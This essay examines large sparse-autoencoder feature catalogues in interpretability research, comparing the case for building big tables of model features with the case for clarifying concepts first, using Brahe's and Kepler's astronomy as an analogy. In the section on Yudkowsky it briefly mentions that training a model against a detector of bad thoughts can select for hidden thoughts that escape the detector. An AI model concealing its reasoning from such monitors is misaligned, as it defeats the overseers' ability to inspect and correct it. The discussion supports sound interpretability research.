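# Large sparse-autoencoder feature catalogues as a test of the tabulation strategy in interpretability

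## How a feature catalogue is built and what the public ones contain

A feature catalogue is a published list of patterns in the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. Researchers find the patterns by training a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on those numbers. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal parts. Each entry usually has its own web page, with example texts that produce the pattern and a short label such as "references to cats". Since 2024, laboratories have published catalogues with millions of entries, too many to label by hand, so language models write almost all of the labels.

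Researchers disagree about what feature catalogues are useful for. Those who favor the tabulation strategy think the way to understand a network is to collect large tables of what its parts do. Others want to clarify the basic concepts first, and some would judge a catalogue only by what people manage to do with it. The disagreement is easier to follow once you know how a single entry is made.

### From neurons to directions

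A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a list of numbers for that token, called the activation, which is a few thousand numbers long in mid-sized models. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, so researchers talk about directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers.

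Reading an activation one neuron at a time works badly, because a single neuron, the unit that produces one number in the list, can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in an image model that fires for both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied at Anthropic, one neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so a researcher learns very little from seeing it fire.

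The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. A feature here is a concept or property that the model itself represents. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. The overlaps do little harm if few features are present at once, as is plausible for language. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a post announcing one of the catalogues, gives the example of a model that draws on relativity for a question about Einstein and on eggs for a text about omelettes, but probably not on relativity for the omelette text. Some researchers now dispute the hypothesis. If it holds, a catalogue should list many directions, only a few of which are in use on any one token.

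Even without superposition, a neuron can come to respond to more than one feature, as Bricken and colleagues show with a simple calculation. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and the text contains one of four equally common features, A to D, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise assigns equal probability to three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The Anthropic group had hoped to build networks in which each neuron responded to a single feature, but this argument and failed experiments led them to leave the network as it was and decompose its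 activations after training.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, who trained SAEs on Google's open Gemma 2 models, the encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f(x), and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of x:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

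The W's are tables of weights and the b's are constant offsets (biases), all learned in training. Each unit in the long list is a latent, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. Each latent has a row in the encoder table, which governs when it fires, and a column in the decoder table, which is its direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each direction by the strength at which its latent fires and adds up the results.

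The function σ keeps most latents silent. Gemma Scope uses one called JumpReLU, which gives every latent i its own threshold θ, also learned:

$$\sigma(z_i) = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Training then lowers a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of latents that fire, multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty for each one. The SAE's L0 is that number averaged over many tokens.

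In a toy example, the activation is (3, 4) and three latents have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), which are used for both encoding and decoding. All biases are zero. The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 3, 4 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. With thresholds of 3.5, 4.5 and 1, only the third latent fires. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exact, so the loss is just the penalty λ for one active latent. If all three thresholds are zero instead, all three latents fire and the decoder returns (3, 0) + (0, 4) + (3, 4) = (6, 8). The loss is then a squared error of 25 plus a penalty of 3λ.

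A second exact solution sets the third threshold above 5 and leaves the other two at zero, so the first two latents together reconstruct (3, 4) with a loss of 2λ. Both solutions are equally accurate, so only the penalty separates them, and it favours the single latent whether or not the language model represents (0.6, 0.8) as one concept. For this reason, Lieberum and colleagues distinguish a latent, which is a direction the SAE has learned, from a feature, which is whatever the model represents and which a latent may or may not match. Earlier papers mostly used "feature" for both, and many web pages still do.

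SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early ones, including Anthropic's, penalised the summed strength of the latents instead of their number. A Top-K SAE keeps the K strongest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but it is somewhat harder to train because a count changes in jumps and has no slope to follow. Lieberum and colleagues train its thresholds on an estimated slope instead. In the successor suite, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) replaced the plain count with a penalty on the squared distance from a target L0, so that they could choose the sparsity in advance.

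SAEs do not rebuild activations exactly. To see how much the error matters, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model gets at predicting text. A larger L0 reduces the loss of performance but makes the description less sparse, and no single L0 is right. Both Gemma Scope papers, published more than a year apart, caution that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE or a good latent.

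### One latent on its way into the catalogue

The latents have no names after training. One example is latent 11195 in an SAE of width 16,384, which Google DeepMind trained on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The figures on its page at Neuronpedia, a website that hosts many of the public catalogues, come from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, about 4.7 million tokens in all, drawn from an open text collection. The latent fired on 0.177 per cent of those tokens, or about 8,000.

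The page also lists the tokens that the latent's direction makes the model more likely to write next. The tokens "cats", "Cats", "Cat" and other spellings rank highest, with scores between 1.6 and 1.9, and "feline" is a little below them. The tokens that it makes least likely are code brackets and stray words, with much weaker scores. The page gives two labels for the latent. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to cats", and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a different prompt, wrote a longer one about cats as a singular or plural noun in general statements and discussions of animals.

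These are automatic labels, short descriptions that a language model writes from texts on which the latent fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe an open version of the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they then asked Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to write a short description based on 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, marked to show where and how strongly the latent fired. Labelling a million latents this way costs about 200 dollars.

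The label depends on which excerpts the labelling model is given. Using only the texts on which the latent fires most strongly tends to produce a precise label that misses the weaker cases, while an even spread over all strengths can make the label too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues expect the method, with its 32-token windows, to do badly on latents that track something over a longer passage. One Neuronpedia prompt gives the labelling model 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most. Labels might also come from natural language autoencoders, a newer Anthropic method that translates activations into text. Neuronpedia's developers report that one of these sometimes produced sensible labels when given a latent's direction instead of an activation, and they ask for someone to test the idea properly.

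Each label then gets a score. In simulation, the older method, a second language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Paulo and colleagues argue that a label should mainly distinguish texts on which the latent fires from texts on which it does not, because any given latent fires in fewer than one in ten thousand contexts. In their detection test, the scoring model gets the label and a mixture of passages and has to pick out those that activate the latent. In fuzzing, it gets passages with some tokens marked and has to judge whether the latent fires on those tokens. The two scores can differ. For example, if a latent fires on the word "the" only in contracts, the label "the word 'the'" could do well on fuzzing and poorly on detection, because it identifies the token but omits the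 context.

Some latents are related more closely to the model's upcoming output than to its input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words connected with reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6 because the texts that activate it have no simple description. For such latents, they devised an intervention score, which measures whether a scoring model assigns the label a higher probability when given text generated with the latent amplified.

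Many of these scores are AUCs, where the AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two passages where the feature fires get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two where it is silent get 0.6 and 0.1. The firing passage scores higher in three of the four firing-silent pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) defines both detection and fuzzing scores this way, and its main finding is that choices in the labelling pipeline dominate the variation in the scores.

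Some pages are less clear than the one for cats. Latent 2878 at layer 20 of the same model fires on 2.1 per cent of tokens, about twelve times as often as the cat latent, and the words it promotes most are "and", "to", "for" and "has". Neuronpedia lists three labels for it, each from a different language model: "sequences of code or structured formatting elements", "Tokens preceding numbers and abbreviations" and "numbers and separators". None of the labels has a score.

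Users can find an entry by searching the labels for a word, or by collecting texts with and without some property and looking for the latents whose average activation differs most between the two sets. The second method resembles the older linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations with labelled examples of one concept. Researchers must choose the concept before they train a probe, but they train an SAE without specifying any concepts.

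Having found a latent, a user can try it out by steering, that is, by changing the model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations. The formula in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

where h is the activation, d the latent's direction and α the strength, negative for suppression. In the toy case, adding the third direction with α = 2 moves (3, 4) to (4.2, 5.6), and the latent's reading goes from 5 to 7. The Qwen Team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, had a model that slipped into Chinese while answering an English prompt. They ranked the latents by strength on the faulty answer, found a Chinese-language one near the top and suppressed it, and the answer came out in English.

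### The public holdings

Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, was the first catalogue to cover every layer of a modern model. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in each layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The three places are the output of attention, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP, which works on each token separately; and the residual stream, the running total to which both add. With 26 layers in the smaller model, 42 in the larger, and two widths at each place, that makes 408 SAEs, which accounts for the "more than 400" of the main release. Counting every sparsity setting separately gives over 2,000. They trained SAEs at only three layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

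Google DeepMind's main release has more than 30 million latents, but the team notes that many of them probably overlap. The same property can persist from one layer to the next and appear in both the narrow and the wide SAE at each layer, so one concept may account for dozens of latents.

Building Gemma Scope took over 20 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and, by Google DeepMind's estimate, about 15 per cent of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Most SAEs in the suite learned from 8 billion tokens. The activations for that many tokens at one place in one layer of the 9B model fill about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, roughly a million copies of the English Wikipedia. Storing the activations was still far cheaper than computing them again for each SAE. These costs explain why outside researchers mostly work with catalogues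 that a company has released.

A few months later, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) did the same for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The group, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, trained SAEs at four positions in each of 32 layers and at two widths, which makes 256 SAEs and about 21 million latents. They used Top-K during training, then replaced the fixed K with a threshold, so that K latents fire on average and whether a latent fires no longer depends on how strong the others are. Their training text came from a public collection, while Google's was proprietary. Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained wider dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, but each covered only one layer of a model whose weights are not public.

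Gemma Scope 2 followed on 19 December 2025 and is much bigger. It covers every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat-tuned versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory to that date, and reports that building it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. For the chat models, McDougall and colleagues further trained the base models' SAEs on the chat models' answers to real user prompts.

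The new suite also adds new kinds of entries. An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model, but does not directly show how the model computed it. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse latents to approximate an MLP's output from its input, which makes it easier to trace how one latent leads to another. A crosscoder is a single dictionary for several layers. Each latent reads from one layer and can help reconstruct that layer and later ones, so a feature that persists across layers need not have a separate entry for each. The suite has crosscoders over four layers of every model, and cross-layer transcoders, which combine the two ideas, for the two smallest models.

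The SAEs use Matryoshka training, named after the nested dolls. The first group of latents must give a fair reconstruction by itself, and so must each larger group that contains it, up to the full width. This is used to counter absorption, in which a latent for something general, such as animals, fails to fire on a text because a more specific one, such as cats, fires instead. An extra penalty removed all latents that fired on more than a tenth of tokens.

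At four layers of each model, users can choose from four widths and three levels of L0 for the residual stream, which gives up to twelve dictionaries for the same activations. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's note to other researchers, recommends a width of about 262,000 and an L0 between 30 and 60 for most purposes. The team also says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, but hopes the tools will be useful to others.

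The main new suite of 2026 is Qwen-Scope, released in May. It covers all layers of seven models in Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token. It contains 544 SAEs and around 37 million latents, counting each layer and sparsity setting separately. In *Qwen-Scope*, the team complains that researchers mostly inspect and label latents after the fact. They present the catalogue as a tool for building models and try it in steering, choosing test questions, filtering data and training.

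| Suite | Released | Models, with layers covered | Widths | Sparsity method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B, three layers | 16 thousand to 1 million | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 32 and 128 thousand | Top-K, then a threshold |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, five sizes, base and chat, all layers | 16 thousand to 1 million | JumpReLU |
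| Qwen-Scope | May 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all layers | 32 to 128 thousand | Top-K |

The subjects of a catalogue's entries depend partly on the text researchers used. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) mapped 16,384 latents from Gemma Scope, grouped by similarity, and found that a large share concerned programming and code, probably because the training data contained so much of it. Many latents also fire very rarely. When Paulo and colleagues ran their 10 million tokens through the SAEs of width 131,000 on Gemma 2 9B, 15 per cent of the latents in an average layer never fired, and 30 per cent fired no more than 200 times. With text closer to the SAEs' training data, the share that never fired fell to 1 per cent. A latent that looks dead may therefore fire on a different kind of document, and a labelling run on the wrong corpus will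 yield few or no examples of it firing.

Individual researchers now publish SAEs too. Chanin, in *Gemma 4 SAEs*, has published a Matryoshka SAE of width 131,000 for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, and has made others for Qwen 3.5 and for Olmo 3, an open model from Allen AI. These efforts are much smaller than the company suites, but they cover newer models.

Neuronpedia, created by former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, collects most of this material. By October 2026 it held more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data, and let users search 50 million latents and other directions. Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope together contain more latents than that, so the search cannot cover everything that laboratories have released. The site now also covers other methods, and its front page lists newer Anthropic ones, such as natural language autoencoders, above the SAE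 suites.

Public access can also end. In September 2024 the interpretability company Goodfire opened a chat interface to Llama 3 8B that let users turn latents up and down, and described how it worked in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE covered a single layer, and Goodfire had trained it on chat logs because latents from ordinary web text were less useful for changing a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 Goodfire added a notice that it had deprecated both the SAE interface and its API. Goodfire's SAE for the larger Llama 3.3 70B is still among the releases on Neuronpedia.

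## The case for collecting tables first

The tabulation strategy begins with a claim about why language models are hard to read. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades most people in the field assumed no one would ever see how a neural network worked inside. Writers on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, often called the huge tables of numbers that make up a trained model "giant inscrutable matrices". Some of them, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, seemed to conclude that researchers should look for a more readable way to build AI.

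The 2023 post *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the LessWrong writer 1a3orn, argues that language models are hard to read because predicting human text is complicated, not because the models are made of matrices. An image model can get by with detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces, but a model that predicts text has to deal with everything people write about, including things that have never existed. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any system that did this as well as GPT-4 would be complicated inside and very hard to read at first, whatever its design. Matrices may even be the easiest option, because researchers can copy every number in a language model from a file, whereas a brain's neurons fire out of step with one another and the strength of even a single connection is hard to measure.

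The post then imagines an astronomer in 1600 who looks at the tables from Tycho Brahe's observatory, calls the movements of the stars giant and inscrutable, and suggests finding another way to understand the heavens. This advice would have led people away from the tables that Johannes Kepler needed to find his laws of planetary motion. In 1a3orn's view, "inscrutable" describes the observer's knowledge, which more work can change.

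*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* mainly argues against waiting for a more readable kind of AI. It doesn't tell anyone to build a catalogue, and 1a3orn admits that the lack of an alternative does not make the matrices easier to read. In the comments, one reader objected that the structure of these models, including superposition, adds to the difficulty, and 1a3orn agreed that the post had made the work sound too easy. Another reader doubted the comparison with astronomy altogether, because engineers choose how to build a network, unlike the motion of the planets.

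The point about superposition can also support the strategy. If some of the difficulty comes from how a network packs its features together, and an SAE can unpack them, then what remains is the complexity of the subject matter. That would be a very long list of fairly simple items, which is what a catalogue is supposed to be. A later reviewer of the post took this view and thought the post's thesis had become more credible with time, citing *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 paper on its dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. But the reviewer added that people can make sense of the inscrutable as long as it is organised, regular and repeatable, and a dictionary's size alone doesn't show that its contents meet this condition.

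Anthropic had expressed similar confidence before anyone had built a large dictionary. In October 2023 its researchers split a layer of 512 neurons in a small model into more than 4,000 features, and a human judge who did not know which were which rated the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, the announcement of that work, said that for the first time the next main obstacle to interpreting large models felt like "engineering rather than science". If so, researchers already had the right kind of unit and needed more computing power and better training methods to find the rest. The announcement gave two further reasons for optimism. The features were largely the same from one model to another, and researchers could get a coarser or finer picture of a model by using fewer or more features.

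By March 2025 the company's researchers were more cautious about the science. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They call interpretability "a pre-paradigmatic field still in search of the right abstractions" and admit that their notion of a feature is still fuzzy. But they want to keep describing what they find, because descriptive work led to many of biology's conceptual breakthroughs. They compare their methods to a microscope and think the best test of them is what people discover with them. This case for tables is more modest than the one from 2023, and I think it is better because it allows that the first tables may use the wrong units.

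### What Kepler got from Brahe

Brahe measured the positions of stars and planets in the late sixteenth century, without a telescope. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 30 arcminutes across. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 18* (2025), part of a blog series on the history of astronomy, reports that the observations available to Ptolemy and Copernicus were accurate to about 10 arcminutes, while Brahe's were rarely off by more than 4.

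Kepler took over the problem of Mars after Brahe died in 1601. *Kepler's Astronomia Nova* (2014), a set of course notes from Tufts University, goes through his calculations. He began with a traditional model in which Mars moves on a circle with the Sun off-centre, and the motion of Mars looks uniform from a third point called the equant. To fit the model, he needed the direction of Mars as seen from the Sun, which matches its direction from the Earth only at opposition, when the Earth passes between the two. Kepler worked out twelve oppositions from Brahe's records, fitted the model to four of them in about seventy rounds of trial and error, and checked it against the other eight. The average error was around 50 arcseconds (less than one arcminute), and the largest was a little over 2 arcminutes.

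The model fitted the observations very well, but it was wrong. It put the centre of the orbit a little more than 0.6 of the way from the Sun to the equant. When Kepler used other observations to calculate the distance of Mars, he found that the centre was about halfway. Moving it there made the predicted directions wrong by as much as 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. According to the website Kepler's Discovery, Kepler noted that Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy no finer than 10 arcminutes, a standard the corrected model would have met. But Kepler trusted Brahe's figures and gave up the model. He later wrote that "those eight minutes pointed the road to a complete reformation in astronomy", in the translation given by Case Western Reserve University's *Kepler Applies the Scientific Method*.

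This history supports the analogy only up to a point. Brahe's tables gave directions in the sky but not distances, and no one can work out an orbit from directions without assuming something about how the planets move. To find distances, Kepler compared observations made 687 days apart, the time Mars takes to go round the Sun. Mars was then back in the same place while the Earth was somewhere else, so he could triangulate. This method works only if Mars goes round the Sun, and in Ptolemy's system it went round the Earth.

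Kepler also measured the orbit from the Sun itself. Earlier astronomers, including Brahe, had measured it from the mean Sun, an empty point near the Sun. Kepler had made this change in his first book, in 1596, before he had Brahe's data, because he believed a force from the Sun moved the planets. The same belief led him to re-examine the Earth's orbit. His book on Mars puts the failure of the old model first, but *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) points out that this almost reverses the real order and that Kepler chose it to persuade his readers.

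These two changes, to the Sun as reference point and to the Earth's orbit, cut the errors for Mars from more than 4 degrees to a few arcminutes. An improvement that large would have been visible in much cruder tables than Brahe's. Brahe's accuracy became essential for the last step, finding the shape of the orbit. Kepler assumed that the line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times. With a circular orbit, this gave errors of about 8 arcminutes in opposite directions at two points on the orbit. A narrower ellipse gave nearly equal errors with the signs reversed, so the true orbit had to lie midway between the two. The ellipse he settled on is only 0.43 per cent narrower than it is long. He tested it on 28 of Brahe's observations and found an average error below 3 arcminutes.

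The history therefore supports collecting tables when someone also has a guess about what explains the entries. The guess can be partly wrong. Kepler, for example, thought the force from the Sun was magnetic. Builders of feature catalogues also have a guess, which Lindsey and colleagues state as the hypothesis that features are the basic units of computation in a model, much as cells are the building blocks of an organism. Researchers can use this hypothesis to decide what to put in the table, but so far it gives them much less idea of how the entries should be related than Kepler's guess gave him.

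Brahe's records were useful for their range as well as their accuracy, since they covered a long period and many positions. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* reports that he compared his observations with the predictions of both systems from 1564, when he was seventeen, until 1601. Kepler needed this range because he used observations 687 days apart and observations well away from opposition. At opposition it makes little difference whether an astronomer uses the true Sun or the mean Sun, but elsewhere the choice can shift the predicted position of Mars by more than a degree. Brahe saw no reason to switch to the true Sun and had not collected his data to settle that question. His records helped answer it anyway, which I think is the best part of the case for tabulation.

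Brahe's quantities also stayed the same when someone else measured them. *Astrometric accuracy during the past 2000 years* (Høg, 2017) shows that the Landgrave of Hesse's observatory in Kassel, with its own observers, reached an accuracy of about 1 arcminute at the same time as Brahe. The Kassel catalogue has a constant error of 6 arcminutes in one coordinate. Because a star's position does not depend on who observes it, historians were able to trace this error to an ancient figure for the Sun's distance that the observers had used.

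The same fact lets modern astronomers check Brahe's own star catalogue. Verbunt and van Gent (2010), in *Three editions of the Star Catalogue of Tycho Brahe*, compared it with positions from the Hipparcos satellite, adjusted for four centuries of stellar movement. Typical errors were about 2 arcminutes, but about 15 per cent of the entries were off by more than 10, probably because of mistakes in calculation or copying. The 1,004 entries cover only about 990 stars because some appear twice, and an earlier historian concluded that Brahe had invented four of the positions. Astronomers and mapmakers all over Europe used handwritten copies anyway. A catalogue can evidently be valuable despite a fair number of bad entries, so a few wrong labels on Neuronpedia would not make the strategy fail. It would be much more serious if a second sparse autoencoder, trained on the same model, found different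 features.

### Predictions that could fail

If feature catalogues are like Brahe's tables, their entries should be accurate and stable. An accurate label lets a reader predict when a latent will fire on texts that weren't used to write the label, including unfamiliar kinds of text. Stability is the equivalent of the agreement between Brahe and Kassel. If two teams train SAEs on the same activations, most latents in one SAE should have a counterpart in the other. A wider SAE should also add detail to a narrower one while keeping its overall structure, as Anthropic implies by comparing SAE width to a resolution knob. SAE training guarantees none of this. If the entries change with the random starting point of training, they partly reflect the SAE as well as the model.

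People who browse a catalogue should also find things they were not looking for. Finding a latent labelled "deception" by searching for that word is weak evidence, since the user supplied the idea. Stronger evidence would be an entry that leads a researcher to a behaviour or mechanism nobody had suspected, which an experiment on the model then confirms. If years of browsing produce only illustrations of what people already believed, the comparison with a microscope fails.

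The most ambitious prediction is that general regularities will appear as coverage grows. The interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata expects understanding to compound as more of the model is mapped. Kepler replaced a long list of planetary positions with a few rules that also gave the positions on other dates. The equivalent for a catalogue would be a rule about how latents are arranged, or how they combine, that also holds for entries and models its discoverer had not examined. This prediction is the hardest to test, because a supporter can always say that the rules have not been found yet. Brahe had been observing for decades before Kepler began work on Mars, and Kepler then needed four years. But if progress comes with coverage, some smaller regularities should appear along the way, and a catalogue that grows a hundredfold without producing any would count against the strategy.

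It is less clear that a catalogue should beat a classifier trained to detect one known concept. Suppose a researcher wants to detect mentions of dogs and has plenty of labelled examples. A linear probe can learn from those examples using the model's full activations, while an SAE is trained without labels and loses some of the information in the activations. Similarly, an astronomer who wants the position of one star tonight would do better to measure it than to look it up in Brahe's catalogue.

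Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, centre their defence of SAEs on this distinction. In the tests where SAEs have done badly, the researcher names the concept in advance and uses the SAE to detect it or steer towards it. In the work they count as successful, the researcher uses the SAE to find the concept, for example to learn which properties of a headline predict how many people will click on it. The concept can be familiar, such as surprise, as long as the researcher did not know beforehand that it was the relevant one.

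The strategy's supporters drew this distinction after the bad results had come in, which is a reason for some caution. Still, the astronomer example in the 2023 post was already about finding unknown laws, so they did not invent the emphasis on discovery to escape the tests. The distinction also does not excuse every bad result. Anyone who holds that latents are the model's own units should expect the latent for dogs to fire when the model is representing dogs, including in kinds of text where a probe trained on a narrow set of examples might go wrong. If the latent misses many of those cases, its catalogue entry is inaccurate, and Kepler relied on the accuracy of his data when he refused to ignore a discrepancy of 8 arcminutes.

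## The case for settling the concepts first

Interpretability researchers do not yet agree on what a catalogue entry should record, and some people conclude that the field should clear up its basic concepts before it collects much more data. Calling an entry inaccurate assumes some agreement of this kind, which astronomers had in Brahe's time.

They call this kind of work deconfusion, a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Yudkowsky works. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, by Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, describes it as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gives the example of infinity. When he was ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians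 of 1700 were just as confused. By the age of twenty Soares no longer was, because he could learn the better concepts that later mathematicians had worked out, whereas a longer table of sums would not have helped.

Soares thinks AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend, is still as poorly understood as infinity was around 1700. He admits that if he tried to say exactly what he means by "optimization", or by "aiming" an AI at a task, he might talk nonsense. Besides thinking harder about definitions, MIRI's researchers were writing software to test their intuitions. They wanted to replace gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that produces today's networks, with a new, more transparent foundation for machine learning.

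### What Yudkowsky wants from interpretability

Yudkowsky writes in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, "We've got no idea what's actually going on inside the giant inscrutable matrices." Graphs of where a model directs its attention are no help, he says, if the question is "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He argues that even a clear answer would not be enough, because learning that a moderately capable system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a stronger system that isn't. He also argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

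He and Soares describe their standard in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The engineers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, could have explained the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do.

The same page praises a result that came from a table of neuron descriptions. Llama 3.1 8B, like many models of 2024, rated 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The research lab Transluce had recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in the model, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the researchers looked up the neurons that were most active on the word "bigger", they found summaries about the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers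 suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer.

Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration, but noted that the fix would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that knowing something related to each of millions of positions is different from knowing everything about the meaning of one. He does not oppose collecting tables. He and Soares once urged a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could find a way to do so, but they guess that the field is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be.

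Yudkowsky set a more specific test on the prediction site Manifold, under the title *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. To count, the pattern must have a meaning that researchers in AI and cognitive science did not already know in 2006. He wanted to exclude results like an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Programmers could write such a fact into a database decades earlier, so finding it inside a network does little to explain how the network holds a conversation. Finding map coordinates or a standard statistical method wouldn't count either. In May 2026 the market's probability of success was 26 per cent, with Yudkowsky as the judge.

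It is less clear what a readable alternative would look like. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* points out that neither evolution nor engineering has produced general intelligence without huge numbers of simple connected units. Any capable system will also have to store an enormous number of facts, such as that tyres are usually black except when muddy. But its designers could still know what a stored belief looks like and how the system updates it and uses it to choose an action. They would then know what kind of thing each entry was, even if there were a billion entries and nobody had read them. A feature catalogue has a great many entries, but it is uncertain what kind of thing each one is.

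### What the tables are tables of

A table of features needs a clear definition of a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper behind much of the later work on SAEs, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found it "quite challenging" to give one. They considered three working definitions and wrote the paper with the last in mind, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to. Nobody can inspect this hypothetical network, so the owner of a catalogue can't use the definition to decide whether the latent for cats is one feature, several, or part of one.

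Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) still concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions of a feature "are elusive", and they are unsure whether superposition is true or only a useful way of talking. The review has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and over a dozen other institutions. Theories of causality and of why networks generalise might one day supply better foundations, but by then researchers had not turned any of them into a way to divide a network into its parts.

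A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), calls features "manipulable internal objects associated with concepts of interest". This definition is good enough to work with, but "of interest" makes it depend on the researcher, so two people with different interests could draw up different but equally correct tables of the same model.

When there is no definition to check a catalogue against, its contents depend on choices made in training the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A narrow SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two fire for a blue square. A wider SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and only one fires. If both reconstruct the activation equally well, the sparsity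 penalty favours the wider SAE. With ten colours and ten shapes, the narrow SAE would have twenty latents and the wider one a hundred.

The larger table is the worse description in this case because it has separate entries for "blue square" and "blue circle", and a reader has to compare their directions to discover that they share a colour. Leask and colleagues found a real example of this problem, a latent for Einstein that breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

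The latents an SAE learns also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on ordinary text generally lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats have one. They also note that pursuing size and sparsity leads, in the limit, to a dictionary with one latent for every data point, which would be very accurate but explain nothing.

Some of what a wider SAE adds is surely real. For example, Anthropic's larger dictionaries had latents for individual chemical elements that its smaller ones lacked. But nothing in a catalogue shows which new entries are discoveries and which are artefacts of the sparsity penalty, so ten times as many entries could mean much less than ten times as much knowledge.

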